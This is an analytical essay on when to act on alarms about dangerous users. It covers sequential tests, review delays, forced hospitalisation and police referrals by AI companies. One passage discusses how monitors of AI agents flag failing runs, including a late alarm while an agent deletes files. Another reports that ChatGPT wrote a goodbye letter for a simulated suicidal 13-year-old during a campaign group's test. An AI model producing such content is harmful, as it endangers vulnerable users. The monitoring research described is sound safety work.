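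This calculation assumes that the second reviewer makes different mistakes from the first. Böttcher and Felder make the same assumption about medical tests and warn that real results may be correlated. Two people who read the same dark short story without knowing that it's fiction will probably make the same mistake. A second check is more useful if it brings in new evidence, such as the user's earlier conversations.

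Böttcher and Felder also show that when two checks must both be positive, their order affects the cost but not how many cases get through. Starting with the check that is cheaper or passes fewer cases usually lowers the cost. That is why software reads a million users' chats first, and people then read about a thousand.

### How long a check can take

A dangerous person may act before a review is finished. Allenbrand therefore counts turnaround time as part of a test's cost. How much harm the delay could do depends on how fast the danger develops and on what the company would do without the review.

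Suppose half of the coming attacks would happen within a day, half of the rest on the next day, and so on. The company's raw flags are too weak to act on, so without a review it would do nothing. Even a slow review is therefore better than none, unless it takes almost four days or longer, by which time about 93% of the attacks would have happened.

An alarm that is 10% likely to be true is different. It is well above the action threshold of 2%, so the company would otherwise respond immediately. A free and instant review still improves the decision, but only by 0.39 units per alarm, because it mainly spares innocent people a visit. That gain disappears if 9% of the attacks happen during the review, which takes about three hours. The table repeats the calculation for slower and faster dangers:

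| Half of the attacks would happen within | Longest useful review, alarm 0.9% likely to be true | Longest useful review, alarm 10% likely to be true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | About 4 hours | 8 minutes |
| 1 day | About 4 days | 3 hours |
| 30 days | About 4 months | 4 days |

A company should review the strongest alarms first, and if it can't review them in time, it should act on them anyway. A backlog of weak alarms does far less damage.

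Doctors also demand less certainty when a patient may deteriorate quickly. In *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) estimated how likely tuberculosis had to be before doctors would treat it, based on their decisions about invented HIV patients. The threshold was about 80% for stable hospital patients and 3.4% for unstable ones. When a common rapid test was available, the probability above which doctors would treat without testing first was 97% for stable patients and 23% for unstable ones. A doctor who was 30% sure would therefore test a stable patient and wait, but treat an unstable one at once.

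### Waiting for more evidence

Waiting can also be a way of checking, since a user who keeps writing keeps providing evidence. In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), the statistician Abraham Wald set out a method for deciding when to stop collecting evidence. After each new observation, the investigator works out how many times more likely it would be if the user were dangerous than if the user were harmless, and multiplies this ratio by the earlier ones. The investigator responds if the product is high enough, closes the case if it is low enough, and otherwise waits for another observation.

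A sequential probability ratio test keeps a running ratio of how likely a user's messages would be from a dangerous user versus a harmless one, and waits until that ratio crosses an upper or lower limit. If false alarms should affect about 5% of harmless users and misses about 10% of dangerous ones, the limits are roughly 0.9/0.05, or 18, and 0.1/0.95, or 0.11. If dangerous users are three times as likely as harmless ones to send a threatening message, three such messages in a row give a ratio of 27, which justifies a response. If dangerous users are half as likely to send an ordinary message, four in a row give 0.06, which is low enough to close the case. In *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved that no test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average.

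Wald's test assumes that a person is always either dangerous or harmless, but a user may write harmlessly for a year and then start planning an attack. Statisticians call the problem of noticing such a shift quickest change detection. One standard method, CUSUM, keeps a running score that rises with each suspicious observation and falls with each innocent one. The score never drops below zero, so a long harmless history can't offset later suspicious observations. The system raises an alarm when the score reaches a set level.

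A lower alarm level catches changes sooner but raises more false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a simulated series whose average shifts slightly at observation 500. With the alarm level at 2, CUSUM detected the change 60 observations late, or about two months at one observation a day. With the level at 1, it raised a false alarm at observation 112.

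When false alarms are rare, the shortest possible average delay in detecting a change is roughly |log α|/D, where α is the rate of false alarms and D measures how different the evidence looks after the change. Because of the logarithm, going from one false alarm per thousand observations to one per million only doubles the delay, and doubling D would bring it back down to where it was. A company that wants few false alarms and quick detection should therefore look for more revealing evidence before it adjusts the alarm level.

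These results count each extra day of delay as equally bad. Losses might instead multiply, for example when a hijacked account spreads malicious links to other accounts. *Quickest detection with exponential penalty for delay* (Poor, 1998) found that CUSUM, the usual method, can then be arbitrarily worse than the best available rule.

Monitors of AI agents also check the same run many times, which gives them more chances to raise a false alarm. If a monitor has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each step, it will wrongly flag about 18% of harmless 20-step runs. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a running ratio much like Wald's. If the ratio is exact, a monitor that waits for it to reach 20 before raising an alarm will wrongly flag at most 5% of successful runs, however long they are. In practice, the researchers have to estimate the ratio from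 past runs, and they set the alarm level using further runs with known outcomes.

Accumulating evidence this way can take too long. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares sequential tests with a simple rule that raises an alarm as soon as one step's score falls below a fixed level. On mathematics problems, the simple rule flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, while the sequential tests caught more of them but much later. Catching more errors is probably worth the wait when the error is a wrong sum, but a late alarm may be nearly useless if an agent is deleting files.

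The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of rule. When each method was allowed to wrongly flag about 30% of correct solutions, the monitors caught over 90% of the wrong ones using scores from a separate checking model, but only about half using scores based on the first model's own confidence.

### Choosing among milder responses

In a graded response, each step has its own threshold. The table uses invented values for a user who may be suicidal, and one unit is again the harm of a needless police visit. B for a police visit is only 3.5 here because officers are less likely to help a suicidal person and may hurt them. The chosen contact is a friend or relative the user named in advance, as OpenAI's trusted contact feature allows.

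| Response | H | B | Better than nothing above | Better than the step before it above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive message | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.2% | – |
| Human review | 0.012 | 2.15 | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Notice to a chosen contact | 0.1 | 2.4 | 4% | 26% |
| Police visit | 1 | 3.5 | 22% | 45% |

The figures for human review come from the row below it, assuming that the reviewer notifies the contact in 90% of true cases and 2% of false ones, and that reading the chat itself does 0.01 units of harm. H is then 0.02 × 0.1 + 0.01, and B is 0.9 × 2.4 − 0.01. The lower threshold for testing is therefore the ordinary action threshold, H/(H + B), applied to the check.

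If an alarm is 29% likely to be true, a police visit is better than doing nothing, since the threshold for that is 22%. But notifying the contact does about 0.63 units of good on average, compared with 0.31 for the visit, so the company should notify the contact. The extra benefit of a more severe response has to outweigh its extra harm, which for a police visit requires a probability of at least 45%. Someone who only compares each response with doing nothing will call the police too often.

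The order of the steps can also change. If the contact lives far away and the user has already taken pills, B for the notice falls almost to zero and an ambulance becomes the sensible choice. The company should recalculate the table for each kind of danger instead of using the same order for all of them.

### Why reversible responses deserve a lower threshold

A response that can be undone does less harm to innocent people because the harm stops when somebody corrects the mistake. It also lets the decision-maker use information that arrives later. Economists studied this second advantage in decisions about building on natural land, since a valley can be built on later but is hard to restore after construction. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in work published the same year, introduced what is now called quasi-option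 value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

Suppose closing an account permanently does 10 units of good if the user is dangerous and 10 units of harm if he isn't, so the threshold is 50%. The company could instead pause the account for a week, by the end of which it will know whether he is dangerous. A pause does 1 unit of harm if he is innocent and 9.5 units of good if he is dangerous, slightly less than permanent closure because he may cause some trouble when the pause begins.

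The threshold for pausing is 1/10.5, or about 10%. The option to pause also raises the threshold for immediate permanent closure from 50% to about 95%, because closure now has to be better than a pause, not just better than doing nothing. At a probability of 60%, closing the account at once does 2 units of good on average, while pausing it first does 5.3, so keeping the decision open for a week adds 3.3 units.

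This argument holds only if the week brings useful information. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) points out that the 1974 paper by Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whatever anyone decided about the land. Information about an alarm may not arrive that way. If the company pauses an account and nobody investigates, the company will know no more after a week than before, and an innocent user will have lost his account for nothing. Sometimes only a response produces the information, as when a user answers a supportive message and explains that he was writing a song.

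Inaction can also be irreversible. Arrow and Fisher compared building, which couldn't be undone, with leaving the land alone, which kept both options open. But if a company leaves a dangerous person alone, the victim may die, and nothing the company learns later can undo that. Option value therefore favours responses that keep the threatened person safe without destroying what the flagged person would return to if cleared. These are often temporary measures taken before the review is complete, so option value isn't a general reason to wait.

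### When mild steps do harm

A mild response can warn a dangerous person. Suppose the company sends messages to users who are planning attacks, and each message does 0.5 units of good on average by calming some of them down. If a message also leads a user to hide before a police visit that would have stopped them, that case loses 49 units. The messages then do net harm if just over 1% of these users hide. This risk is probably much smaller for suicidal users, who may welcome a message. For people who threaten others, starting with a quiet review is often safer than sending a message, even though the message seems gentler.

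Checks can also intrude on people who were never flagged. The 377 units of good in the chatbot example came from monitoring a million users, which is less than 0.0004 units per user. If knowing that a stranger might read their chats harms the average user by more than about 1/2,650 of a needless police visit, the scheme does more harm than good. Nobody knows whether the harm is that large, but a company that counts only the harm to flagged users could miss harm that outweighs the scheme's benefits.

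Small omissions matter most when a check seems nearly harmless, because the formula then recommends it for almost everyone. In *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* (2015), Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues calculated how likely prostate cancer must be to justify a biopsy, which removes a tissue sample. Counting only deaths, they got a threshold of 0%, which means doing a biopsy at the slightest suspicion. They write that no doctor or patient would agree. That figure appears to leave out the biopsy's own 0.09% risk of death, and including it raises the threshold to about 1%. When they instead counted erectile dysfunction after surgery as the main harm, the threshold rose to 21%.

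Tests that do little harm themselves can also lead to harmful responses. Tsalatsanis and colleagues describe a campaign in which medical societies representing 374,000 US doctors listed tests that doctors order too often. One typical item advises against yearly heart tracings (ECGs) for low-risk patients without symptoms because, although the tracing is painless, false positives lead to needless invasive procedures.

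The chatbot company could make the same mistake by loosening its detector to catch the one dangerous user in ten that it misses. Suppose the looser detector flags another 99,000 harmless people. Even if reviewing them cost nothing and the reviewers stayed as accurate as before, the reviewers would still refer 2% of these people to the police. The police would then visit about 1,980 more innocent people to gain a 90% chance of finding one more dangerous user.

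## What happens to people when an alarm brings police or forced treatment?

So far, our examples have counted each needless police visit as one unit of harm, regardless of what happens during it. On 20 October 2025, an AI system's alarm brought armed police to four teenagers outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. None of the teenagers had a gun. Several investigations and a lawsuit have since reconstructed how it happened, almost minute by minute.

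### A gun alarm in Baltimore County

The county's schools use software from the company Omnilert to search security camera images for objects that look like guns. Omnilert's staff review the stronger alerts before passing them to the schools (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). The school district's safety staff then confirm the alert and call the police, or cancel it.

At 7:04 p.m., the software flagged Taki Allen, who was holding a bag of crisps while he waited with friends for a lift home after football practice. Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026) reports that the teenagers' legal complaint put the software's confidence that it had found a gun at 90%. The Baltimore Banner reported that Omnilert blamed the lighting on the bag, while the state's inspector general for education blamed the position and angle of Allen's hand. The company's reviewers missed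 the mistake and forwarded the alert, according to the complaint as summarised in *Omnilert*, by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the teenagers.

By 7:06, two school safety officials and a colleague from the police department had looked at the image and cancelled the alert. But the alert had gone to 15 people, and the school's principal had opened it on a phone. The inspector general found that someone enlarging the image on a phone could overlook the text message announcing the cancellation. At 7:17, the principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school. It was after school hours, so the officer called the local police station.

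The first officer arrived at 7:23 in response to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon", according to Baltimore County Public Schools (2025). According to the complaint, at least six police cars came, and officers drew their guns, made Allen and his three teenage friends kneel, then handcuffed and searched all four. The three friends weren't holding the object in the alert. A month later, Allen was in therapy and avoided the benches where it happened, his grandfather told the Banner.

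This response wasn't justified, because a two-minute check had already shown that the alarm was almost certainly false. Without that check, it might have been right to send officers even if the alarm was unlikely to be true, because B is very large when a fast police response to a pupil with a gun could save many lives. The principal and the police acted on the probability from before the check. The description "a suspicious person with a weapon" also left out that the suspicion came from software, so the officers had little reason to doubt it.

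The district has received thousands of alerts since 2023, and the inspector general found that fewer than 1% required a call to the police. When so few alerts require police, even a small share of missed cancellations can cause a large share of police responses. Suppose staff review 10,000 alerts, correctly identify the 100 that warrant a police response, and cancel the other 9,900. If 1% of those cancellations fail to reach someone who then calls the police, officers will respond to 99 cancelled alerts, and about half of all police responses will be mistakes.

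More accurate reviewers wouldn't stop police from responding to alerts that have already been canceled. The Lawyers' Committee recommended that police dispatch systems log cancellations automatically and that dispatchers check whether an alert is still active before sending police. The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts. Each extra recipient who can call the police but can't cancel an alert is another person who could send officers to a false alarm.

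### What a count of harmful visits leaves out

A more common response to an alarm about someone at home is a welfare check, an unannounced visit, usually by police, to see whether the person is safe. A count of people killed, injured or arrested during welfare checks would show that visits can go badly wrong, but estimating how dangerous a visit is also requires the number of visits.

The number of deaths during welfare checks isn't enough to judge whether police should stop making them or make more. Suppose ten people a year die during these checks, and one check in 2,000 saves a life. If police make 10,000 checks a year, they save five people, half as many as die. If they make a million, they save 500, which is 50 times as many as die.

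Even if we knew the number of visits, we would still have to separate the deaths of people who were in danger from the deaths of people who weren't, because harm to the first group reduces B and harm to the second is H. Some of those in danger would have died even without a visit, for example if they had already taken an overdose when the officers arrived.

The count depends on how officials label a call and when they stop counting. The Baltimore officers were responding to a reported weapon, so a count of welfare checks would exclude that case. A count of deaths at the scene would exclude a person who goes calmly to hospital with the police and dies by suicide a month later.

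### Sending clinicians instead

Denver's STAR programme (Support Team Assistance Response) sends mental health clinicians and paramedics instead of police to some emergency calls about people who aren't violent, such as someone who is drunk in public or trespassing. The teams handled 748 incidents in the six months after the programme began in June 2020, according to Mother Jones' *Denver Deployed Mental Health Workers Instead of Police* (2022).

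Dee and Pyne (2022), in *A community response approach to mental health and substance abuse crises*, compared crime reports in the neighbourhoods the teams served with those elsewhere in the city. Reports of less serious crimes fell by 34% relative to the other neighbourhoods, a reduction of about 1,400 offences over the pilot. They found no detectable increase in more serious crimes, which the police still handled (Stanford University, 2022). They also estimated that handling an offence costs about $150 through STAR and about $600 through the criminal justice system (Science News, *How having health care workers handle nonviolent police calls may impact crime*).

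Part of the fall in crime is a change in what gets recorded, because an officer might cite a drunk person for an offence that a clinician doesn't record. But even if each of the 748 incidents would otherwise have produced one recorded offence, that leaves a drop of about 650 offences unexplained. Dee and Pyne think that people who got help went on to commit fewer offences. That is possible, but it would be a large effect for one visit per incident to have within six months, so I trust the direction of the result more than its size.

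Whether clinicians injure fewer people than officers do matters more for responding to an alarm, but that can't be answered from a study of crime reports. If they do, the action threshold falls because a visit does less harm both to people who were fine, which lowers H, and to people who were in danger, which raises B. In the earlier example of a suicidal user, a police visit had an H of 1 and a B of 3.5, so its threshold was 22%. If a clinician's visit had an H of 0.5 and a B of 5, its threshold would be 9%.

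The Denver teams went only to nonviolent calls, so their results are relevant to an alarm about someone who is confused or suicidal, but are of very little use in deciding how to respond to someone who has threatened to shoot an ex-girlfriend.

### Software that monitors pupils

Schools can also send a counsellor instead of an officer. According to EFF, a digital rights group, about 1,500 American school districts use Gaggle, a program that monitors what pupils write and store on their school accounts and alerts staff to signs of self-harm, violence and other problems.

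Gaggle sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 that came from homework, according to an Associated Press analysis published by Fortune (2025). A little over a third of the alerts were true in some sense, which is better than the 29% in the invented chatbot example, but an alert could count as an issue without anyone's life being in danger. The figures also leave out pupils in trouble whom the software never flagged, because the district can't count them.

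In a school district in Vancouver, Washington, alerts flagged nearly 2,200 pupils, about 10% of the total, within a year. One girl was called to the principal's office over a short story with a mildly violent scene. Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* reports that a counsellor there defended false alarms because they let her meet pupils she might not otherwise have met. If a false alarm leads only to a friendly chat, H may be close to zero. But Value the Markets' *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance* reports that the Vancouver records suggest alerts may have revealed the sexuality or gender identity of at least six pupils to school officials.

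In Polk County, Florida, Gaggle flagged about 500 pupils over four years, and at least 72 of them, about one in seven, were arrested or hospitalised against their will, according to Futurism. Florida requires schools to tell the police when a pupil hints at violence, so staff there can't always call a counsellor instead.

Gaggle claims to have saved 5,790 pupils' lives between 2018 and 2023. EFF objects that the company devised its own measure and keeps secret how its software works. Counting lives saved requires an estimate of how likely each pupil was to die if nobody had responded. In and around Pittsburgh, about 1.1% of a group of adults who were brought to emergency departments as a danger to themselves or others, and then released, died by suicide or overdose within three months. If flagged pupils were in as much danger as those adults and every response worked, Gaggle would have had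 to flag about 526,000 pupils to save 5,790 lives. The claim is hard to believe, given how many alerts in Lawrence concerned nothing at all.

The software may still have saved some lives. A 2023 report by the research organisation RAND found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote it, pointed out that more alerts won't prevent suicides if a school has too few counsellors to respond. In such a school, B is close to zero no matter how accurate the software is.

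### Forced hospitalisation

The figure for the released adults comes from a study of Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh. If someone there seems dangerous because of a mental illness, a relative can call a public hotline, and the police may then take the person to an emergency department. Officers can also start the process themselves. A doctor must evaluate the person within two hours and can order a hospital stay of up to five days, which a court can extend.

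Comparing the people doctors hospitalise with the people they release would be misleading, because doctors presumably hospitalise those who worry them most. Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025), in *A Danger to Self and Others*, avoided this problem by using differences between doctors. A doctor who becomes free takes the most urgent case in the queue, so whether a patient sees a strict or a lenient doctor is largely luck. A doctor near the strict end hospitalised 93% of patients, compared with 64% for one near the lenient end.

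If strict doctors' patients do worse, and the patients were otherwise alike, the extra hospitalisations are the likely cause. The size of the effect is the difference in outcomes divided by the difference in hospitalisation rates. For example, if strict doctors hospitalised 29 percentage points more of their patients, and their patients' death rate was 0.29 points higher, hospitalisation would raise the risk of death by 1 point for patients whose hospitalisation depended on which doctor they saw.

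The study covered 16,630 first evaluations of adults under 65 between June 2014 and the end of 2023. These are its estimates for patients whom some doctors would have hospitalised and others would have released:

| Within three months of the evaluation | If released | If hospitalised |
|---|---|---|
| Charged with a violent crime | 3.3% | 5.9% |
| Died by suicide or overdose | 1.1% | 2.1% |

Hospitalisation nearly doubled both of the dangers it was supposed to prevent. Disruption to people's lives may be part of the reason. Hospitalised patients earned $1,128 less in the following quarter, a fall of 19%. Among people who hadn't stayed in a homeless shelter in the previous year, hospitalisation raised the share who used one in the next month by 1.5 percentage points. It didn't make patients more likely to receive outpatient care later, though such care might have made up for some of these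 harms.

The results apply only to borderline cases, where a strict doctor would hospitalise the patient and a lenient one would not. These made up about 43% of the evaluations. If every doctor would hospitalise a man who has just tried to kill himself, there is no similar patient at home to compare him with, so the study can't show whether hospital helps him.

Hospitalisation may greatly help clear cases, the people whom any doctor would hospitalise. Doctors hospitalised 78% of everyone they evaluated. Suppose the 57% who weren't borderline were all clear cases. Then of every 100 people evaluated, doctors hospitalised 57 clear cases and 21 borderline ones. The borderline group would suffer about 0.21 extra deaths. If hospitalisation cut the clear cases' risk of death by just 0.4 percentage points, it would prevent about as many deaths as it caused, and a larger cut would make the whole system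 beneficial. The county would still do better to release more of the borderline patients.

deBoer, in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, doubts that patients really see doctors at random, and that doctors affect patients only through the decision to hospitalise. The first doubt is the weaker one. Patients' recorded traits, such as age and past criminal charges, helped to predict who was hospitalised but not how strict their doctor was. Emanuel and her co-authors also left out returning patients, children and the elderly, for whom hospitals sometimes choose a particular doctor.

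The second doubt, which is harder to dismiss, is that lenient doctors might also be better at calming people down or persuading a family to watch over them. Their patients could then do better for reasons unrelated to avoiding hospital. Treatment by the stricter doctors on the ward can't explain the difference, because other doctors treat the patients there. Even if the doubt is right, the study would still show that seeing a stricter doctor made patients worse off. The paper is preliminary and covers one county with a high hospitalisation rate. Borderline patients in a place that hospitalises fewer people would probably be more seriously ill.

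Other research points in a similar direction, but the evidence is weaker. Emanuel and colleagues cite many studies that found a raised risk of suicide just after people leave psychiatric hospital. That alone doesn't show that hospitals cause suicides, because people usually enter them when their risk is already high. The review also cites a study in which patients who felt coerced into hospital were more likely to attempt suicide later. Another study it cites, of emergency patients in California who had harmed themselves, found no clear evidence that hospitalizing them reduced their risk of suicide.

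The case for forced treatment rests mainly on the danger being short-lived. Most people who die by suicide have considered it only briefly beforehand, and most violent offences are impulsive, so a few days under supervision could get someone past the period of greatest risk. *Taking an Evidence-Based Approach to Involuntary Psychiatric Hospitalization*, published in *Psychiatric Services*, calls the practice "potentially lifesaving" and discusses the ethical and practical obstacles to testing it in randomised trials.

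Doctors also face pressure that has little to do with the patient's interests. In 2012, a mentally ill man opened fire at a psychiatric hospital in Pittsburgh, leaving two people dead and seven injured. Staff had been considering whether to have him evaluated for forced hospitalisation. Emanuel and her co-authors think the attack affected later decisions about borderline patients. A doctor may be publicly blamed if a released patient kills someone, but probably won't be if a hospitalised patient loses a job and dies two months later. A doctor who responds to that difference will hospitalise people whose risk is too low to justify it.

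### How large is H compared with B?

The Allegheny figures allow a rough estimate of how much danger a person must be in before forced hospitalisation prevents more deaths than it causes. Of every 100 borderline patients, about 1.1 would die by suicide or overdose within three months if released, and 2.1 if hospitalised. Nobody knows how many of the 1.1 hospitalisation would save. But if it saves some of them, it must cause that many more deaths among the others for the total to reach 2.1.

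The table shows this calculation for different success rates. The threshold is the risk of death within three months above which hospitalisation saves lives on balance.

| Share of expected deaths that hospital prevents | Deaths it causes per 100 borderline patients | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.1 | 2.1% |
| Half | 1.6 | 3.0% |
| One in five | 1.2 | 5.8% |
| None | 1.0 | None |

Even if hospital treatment saved everyone who would otherwise have died, a person would need a risk of at least 2.1%, almost twice that of the borderline patients. The true threshold is probably higher, because no hospital prevents every death and the table leaves out violence and the loss of jobs and liberty. The calculation also assumes that hospital is as dangerous for high-risk patients as for borderline ones, but the study provides no way to check this.

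A threshold of 2% or 3% is for the chance of dying, not of being suicidal, so it is harder to meet than it sounds. Suppose 29% of the users a chatbot company flags for self-harm are suicidal, and 3% of suicidal users would die within three months. A flagged user's risk of death is then about 0.9%, too low for forced hospitalisation in any row of the table. A message or a call from a friend has a much lower threshold and could still be worthwhile.

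Whoever sends the police to a suicidal person should therefore include what happens after the visit in H and B. Where officers can take people straight to an emergency department, and doctors there hospitalise most of those they evaluate, a visit that goes smoothly may still lead to a harmful hospital stay. For people in immediate danger, however, hospitalisation can do more good than harm. If 100 people each have a 20% risk of dying and hospitalisation prevents half of those deaths, hospitalising them all would save about nine lives after subtracting the deaths it causes.

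## When should an AI company report a user to the police?

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Employees read the conversations and discussed whether to warn the Canadian police. Some of them wanted to, according to the Wall Street Journal. The company banned the account but didn't contact the police.

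OpenAI later gave two reasons for not contacting the police. The first was its own rule, which required an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as quoted in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* by the law professor Michael Geist. The second was that unannounced police visits can distress young people and their families. That worry was reasonable, because some police visits go badly.

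On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people. When the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered a second ChatGPT account that its system for detecting returning banned users had missed, and reported it to the police. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned the company's executives to Ottawa and said afterwards that they had offered no "substantial new safety protocols".

OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), answered him in a letter on 26 February that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, because a user planning violence may not mention the target, the means and the timing in a chat. Under the new criteria, the company would have referred the account it banned in June. She also promised a direct line to the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the level at which the software raises an alarm. OpenAI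 had begun revising its criteria with outside experts several months before the letter, so the killings can't have been the only cause of the changes.

Judging the old rule requires knowing how many other accounts looked like the killer's in June 2025, and what the police would have done about them. Letting one killer through doesn't prove the rule was wrong, because any rule short of reporting everyone will let some through. The account also looks different now that everybody knows who owned it.

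Suppose the looser criteria send the police 500 more users a year, one of whom would otherwise kill eight people, and the police prevent one such attack in ten. The extra referrals then save 0.8 lives a year on average, or one life for every 625 referrals. That is probably worthwhile if the other users only get an awkward visit from the police, but much less clearly so if many of them go to jail.

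One in ten may even be optimistic for this case. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police said after the attack that officers had already been to the home over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns there that were later returned. A referral would have given the police new evidence, but it would have come eight months before the attack, and they already knew about the danger.

### What "imminent" and "credible" should mean

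An attack eight months away isn't imminent, so OpenAI's reviewers may have applied their rule correctly, but the rule itself is harder to defend. How soon an attack might happen affects how quickly someone has to respond, but it doesn't settle whether the attack is likely or how many people it would kill. If the danger is months away, the police have time to make enquiries quietly before they knock on any doors. This lowers H, which is a reason to refer the case at a lower probability.

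A distant danger can also justify waiting, as long as evidence keeps coming in. After OpenAI banned the user, it got no new evidence from that account, and it didn't know about the second one. A ban without a police referral makes sense for someone who would only misuse the chatbot, but if the user might kill people, it removes a tool without reducing the danger, and fewer people are watching.

OpenAI could instead have left the account open and watched it closely, but the chatbot might then have helped with the planning, and the company would have looked terrible if an attack followed. A non-urgent referral alongside the ban would have avoided both problems, but it would have involved the police.

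"Credible" is a more useful test because it concerns how likely the alarm is to be true. But a rule that requires a target, a means and a date will miss most real plans. If 60% of dangerous users mention each of these, independently of the others, only 22% mention all three.

A missing detail should lower the probability that a user is dangerous, but it shouldn't decide the case by itself. In the invented chatbot example, a case that reviewers escalate has a 29% chance of involving a dangerous user, or odds of about 0.4 to 1. Suppose 60% of dangerous users name a target, compared with 20% of harmless users whose chats get this far. The absence of a named target then halves the odds, because 40% of dangerous users and 80% of harmless ones don't name one, and the probability falls to 17%. That is far above the 2% threshold for a police visit that always prevents an attack, and slightly below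 the 20% threshold for one that does so one time in ten. So the flexible criteria are right if the police are reasonably good at preventing attacks, but OpenAI has published nothing about how often they succeed.

### What the companies do now

OpenAI still uses software to flag conversations for human readers, then assesses the risk against structured criteria and refers a few cases to the police. For self-harm, the company says ChatGPT instead shows suicidal users local crisis services, encourages them to talk to a professional or someone they trust, and in the most serious cases tells them to seek emergency help. Teenagers are a partial exception. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote in September 2025 that OpenAI would try to reach a suicidal teenager's parents and would contact the authorities if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent.

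This difference makes sense given the evidence about forced hospitalisation. A suicidal person can accept or refuse help, and there are milder responses that don't involve the police. If a man is planning to shoot his ex-girlfriend, she can do nothing about a chat she has never seen, and a supportive message to him may not protect her.

However, danger to others and danger to oneself often occur together. The Florida analyst who planned to shoot his ex-girlfriend also planned to shoot himself. The Brazilian farmer whom OpenAI reported had written about attacking schools, churches or police officers so that officers would kill him, according to Вечерний Бишкек's *В Бразилии фермера арестовали за обсуждение убийства сына с ChatGPT* (2026), a Kyrgyz summary of BBC reporting. Sending armed police is especially dangerous when the person wants them to kill him. Whoever refers such a case should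 tell the police about this wish, because it changes how they should approach the house.

Parents and friends are the main alternative to the police. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, and OpenAI may notify them if its software and reviewers detect signs of acute distress. It tells them only what they need to support the child and doesn't show them the chats. Constantin reports that since July 2026 OpenAI has also alerted linked parents when it closes a teenager's account over violence, and that it is working on alerts for temporary pauses. Adults can choose a trusted contact for OpenAI to notify.

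These notices help only if they are sent. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Harm posed as children in crisis to test OpenAI's promises, and the company failed to notify the parents in almost every case, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). In one chat, ChatGPT wrote a goodbye letter for a simulated 13-year-old. The group campaigns against OpenAI and chose the conversations itself, so the test can't show how often real parents miss a warning. But if alerts almost never arrive, their B is close to zero.

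Anthropic describes its policy in less detail. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* that the company's privacy policy, in force since 10 September 2026, lets it share personal data with the police when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". A separate policy on government requests has an exception for emergencies that may lead to imminent injury or death. Dellinger (2026), in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’*, takes this to be the exception Anthropic used in its Florida case.

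Anthropic's privacy policy is worded much more broadly than OpenAI's rule. It covers property, doesn't require the harm to be imminent, and makes no exception for self-harm. This doesn't mean Anthropic reports more people, because a privacy policy sets out what a company is allowed to do, while OpenAI's rule describes when it intends to act. Users can't learn from the policy when Anthropic's reviewers would call the police.

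### What happened to the people reported

The Florida analyst is the clearest case of a true alarm, because most of the evidence against him came from outside the chat. Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* reports that he repeatedly called and texted his ex-girlfriend and sent her photographs of guns. He told ChatGPT that he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun. He might never have fired them, but the stalking was already harming her, and the police could establish that without predicting what he would do next.

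The Brazilian case is much less certain. The farmer wrote to ChatGPT for almost two months. He claimed to have offered someone 50,000 to kill him and his eight-year-old son, and said the man refused because a child was involved. The Ministry of Justice passed OpenAI's information to the state police on 16 June 2026, four days before the date by which officers believed the farmer meant to kill the boy. They arrested him on 19 June.

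The police found a noose and four bottles of unidentified substances in the house of a Brazilian man who had told ChatGPT that he wanted to kill his son. Their head of cybercrime said that "everything the platform reported to us was confirmed", according to InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), a Ukrainian version of the BBC's report. That seems too strong. The noose suggests that the man was thinking about suicide, but it is weak evidence that he planned to kill his son. The bottles could matter a great deal, since he had searched for information about poisons including ricin, but in September the police were still waiting for the laboratory results. They were also searching his phone for signs that he had begun to prepare.

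Prosecutors had not charged him by the time of that report, despite his 54 days in custody. His lawyer says he was just writing nonsense to a chatbot.

Investigators received only his side of the conversation, which makes it harder to tell whether the lawyer is right. If the chatbot suggested a dark story and he played along, his words would be much weaker evidence of a plan. *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026), the BBC's original report, cites specialists who stress the need to analyse whole conversations. OpenAI's reviewers read the surrounding conversation before they decide, and the police should have at least as much context because they can lock someone up.

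In September 2026, Anthropic reported a 30-year-old woman in Florida who had told Claude at 5:10 one morning that she would "shoot up" the county sheriff's office. About 20 hours later, she added that she had got a new gun. The software flagged the messages, reviewers read them, and deputies arrested her at home without incident. She told them she used Claude like a diary. She faces up to 15 years in prison.

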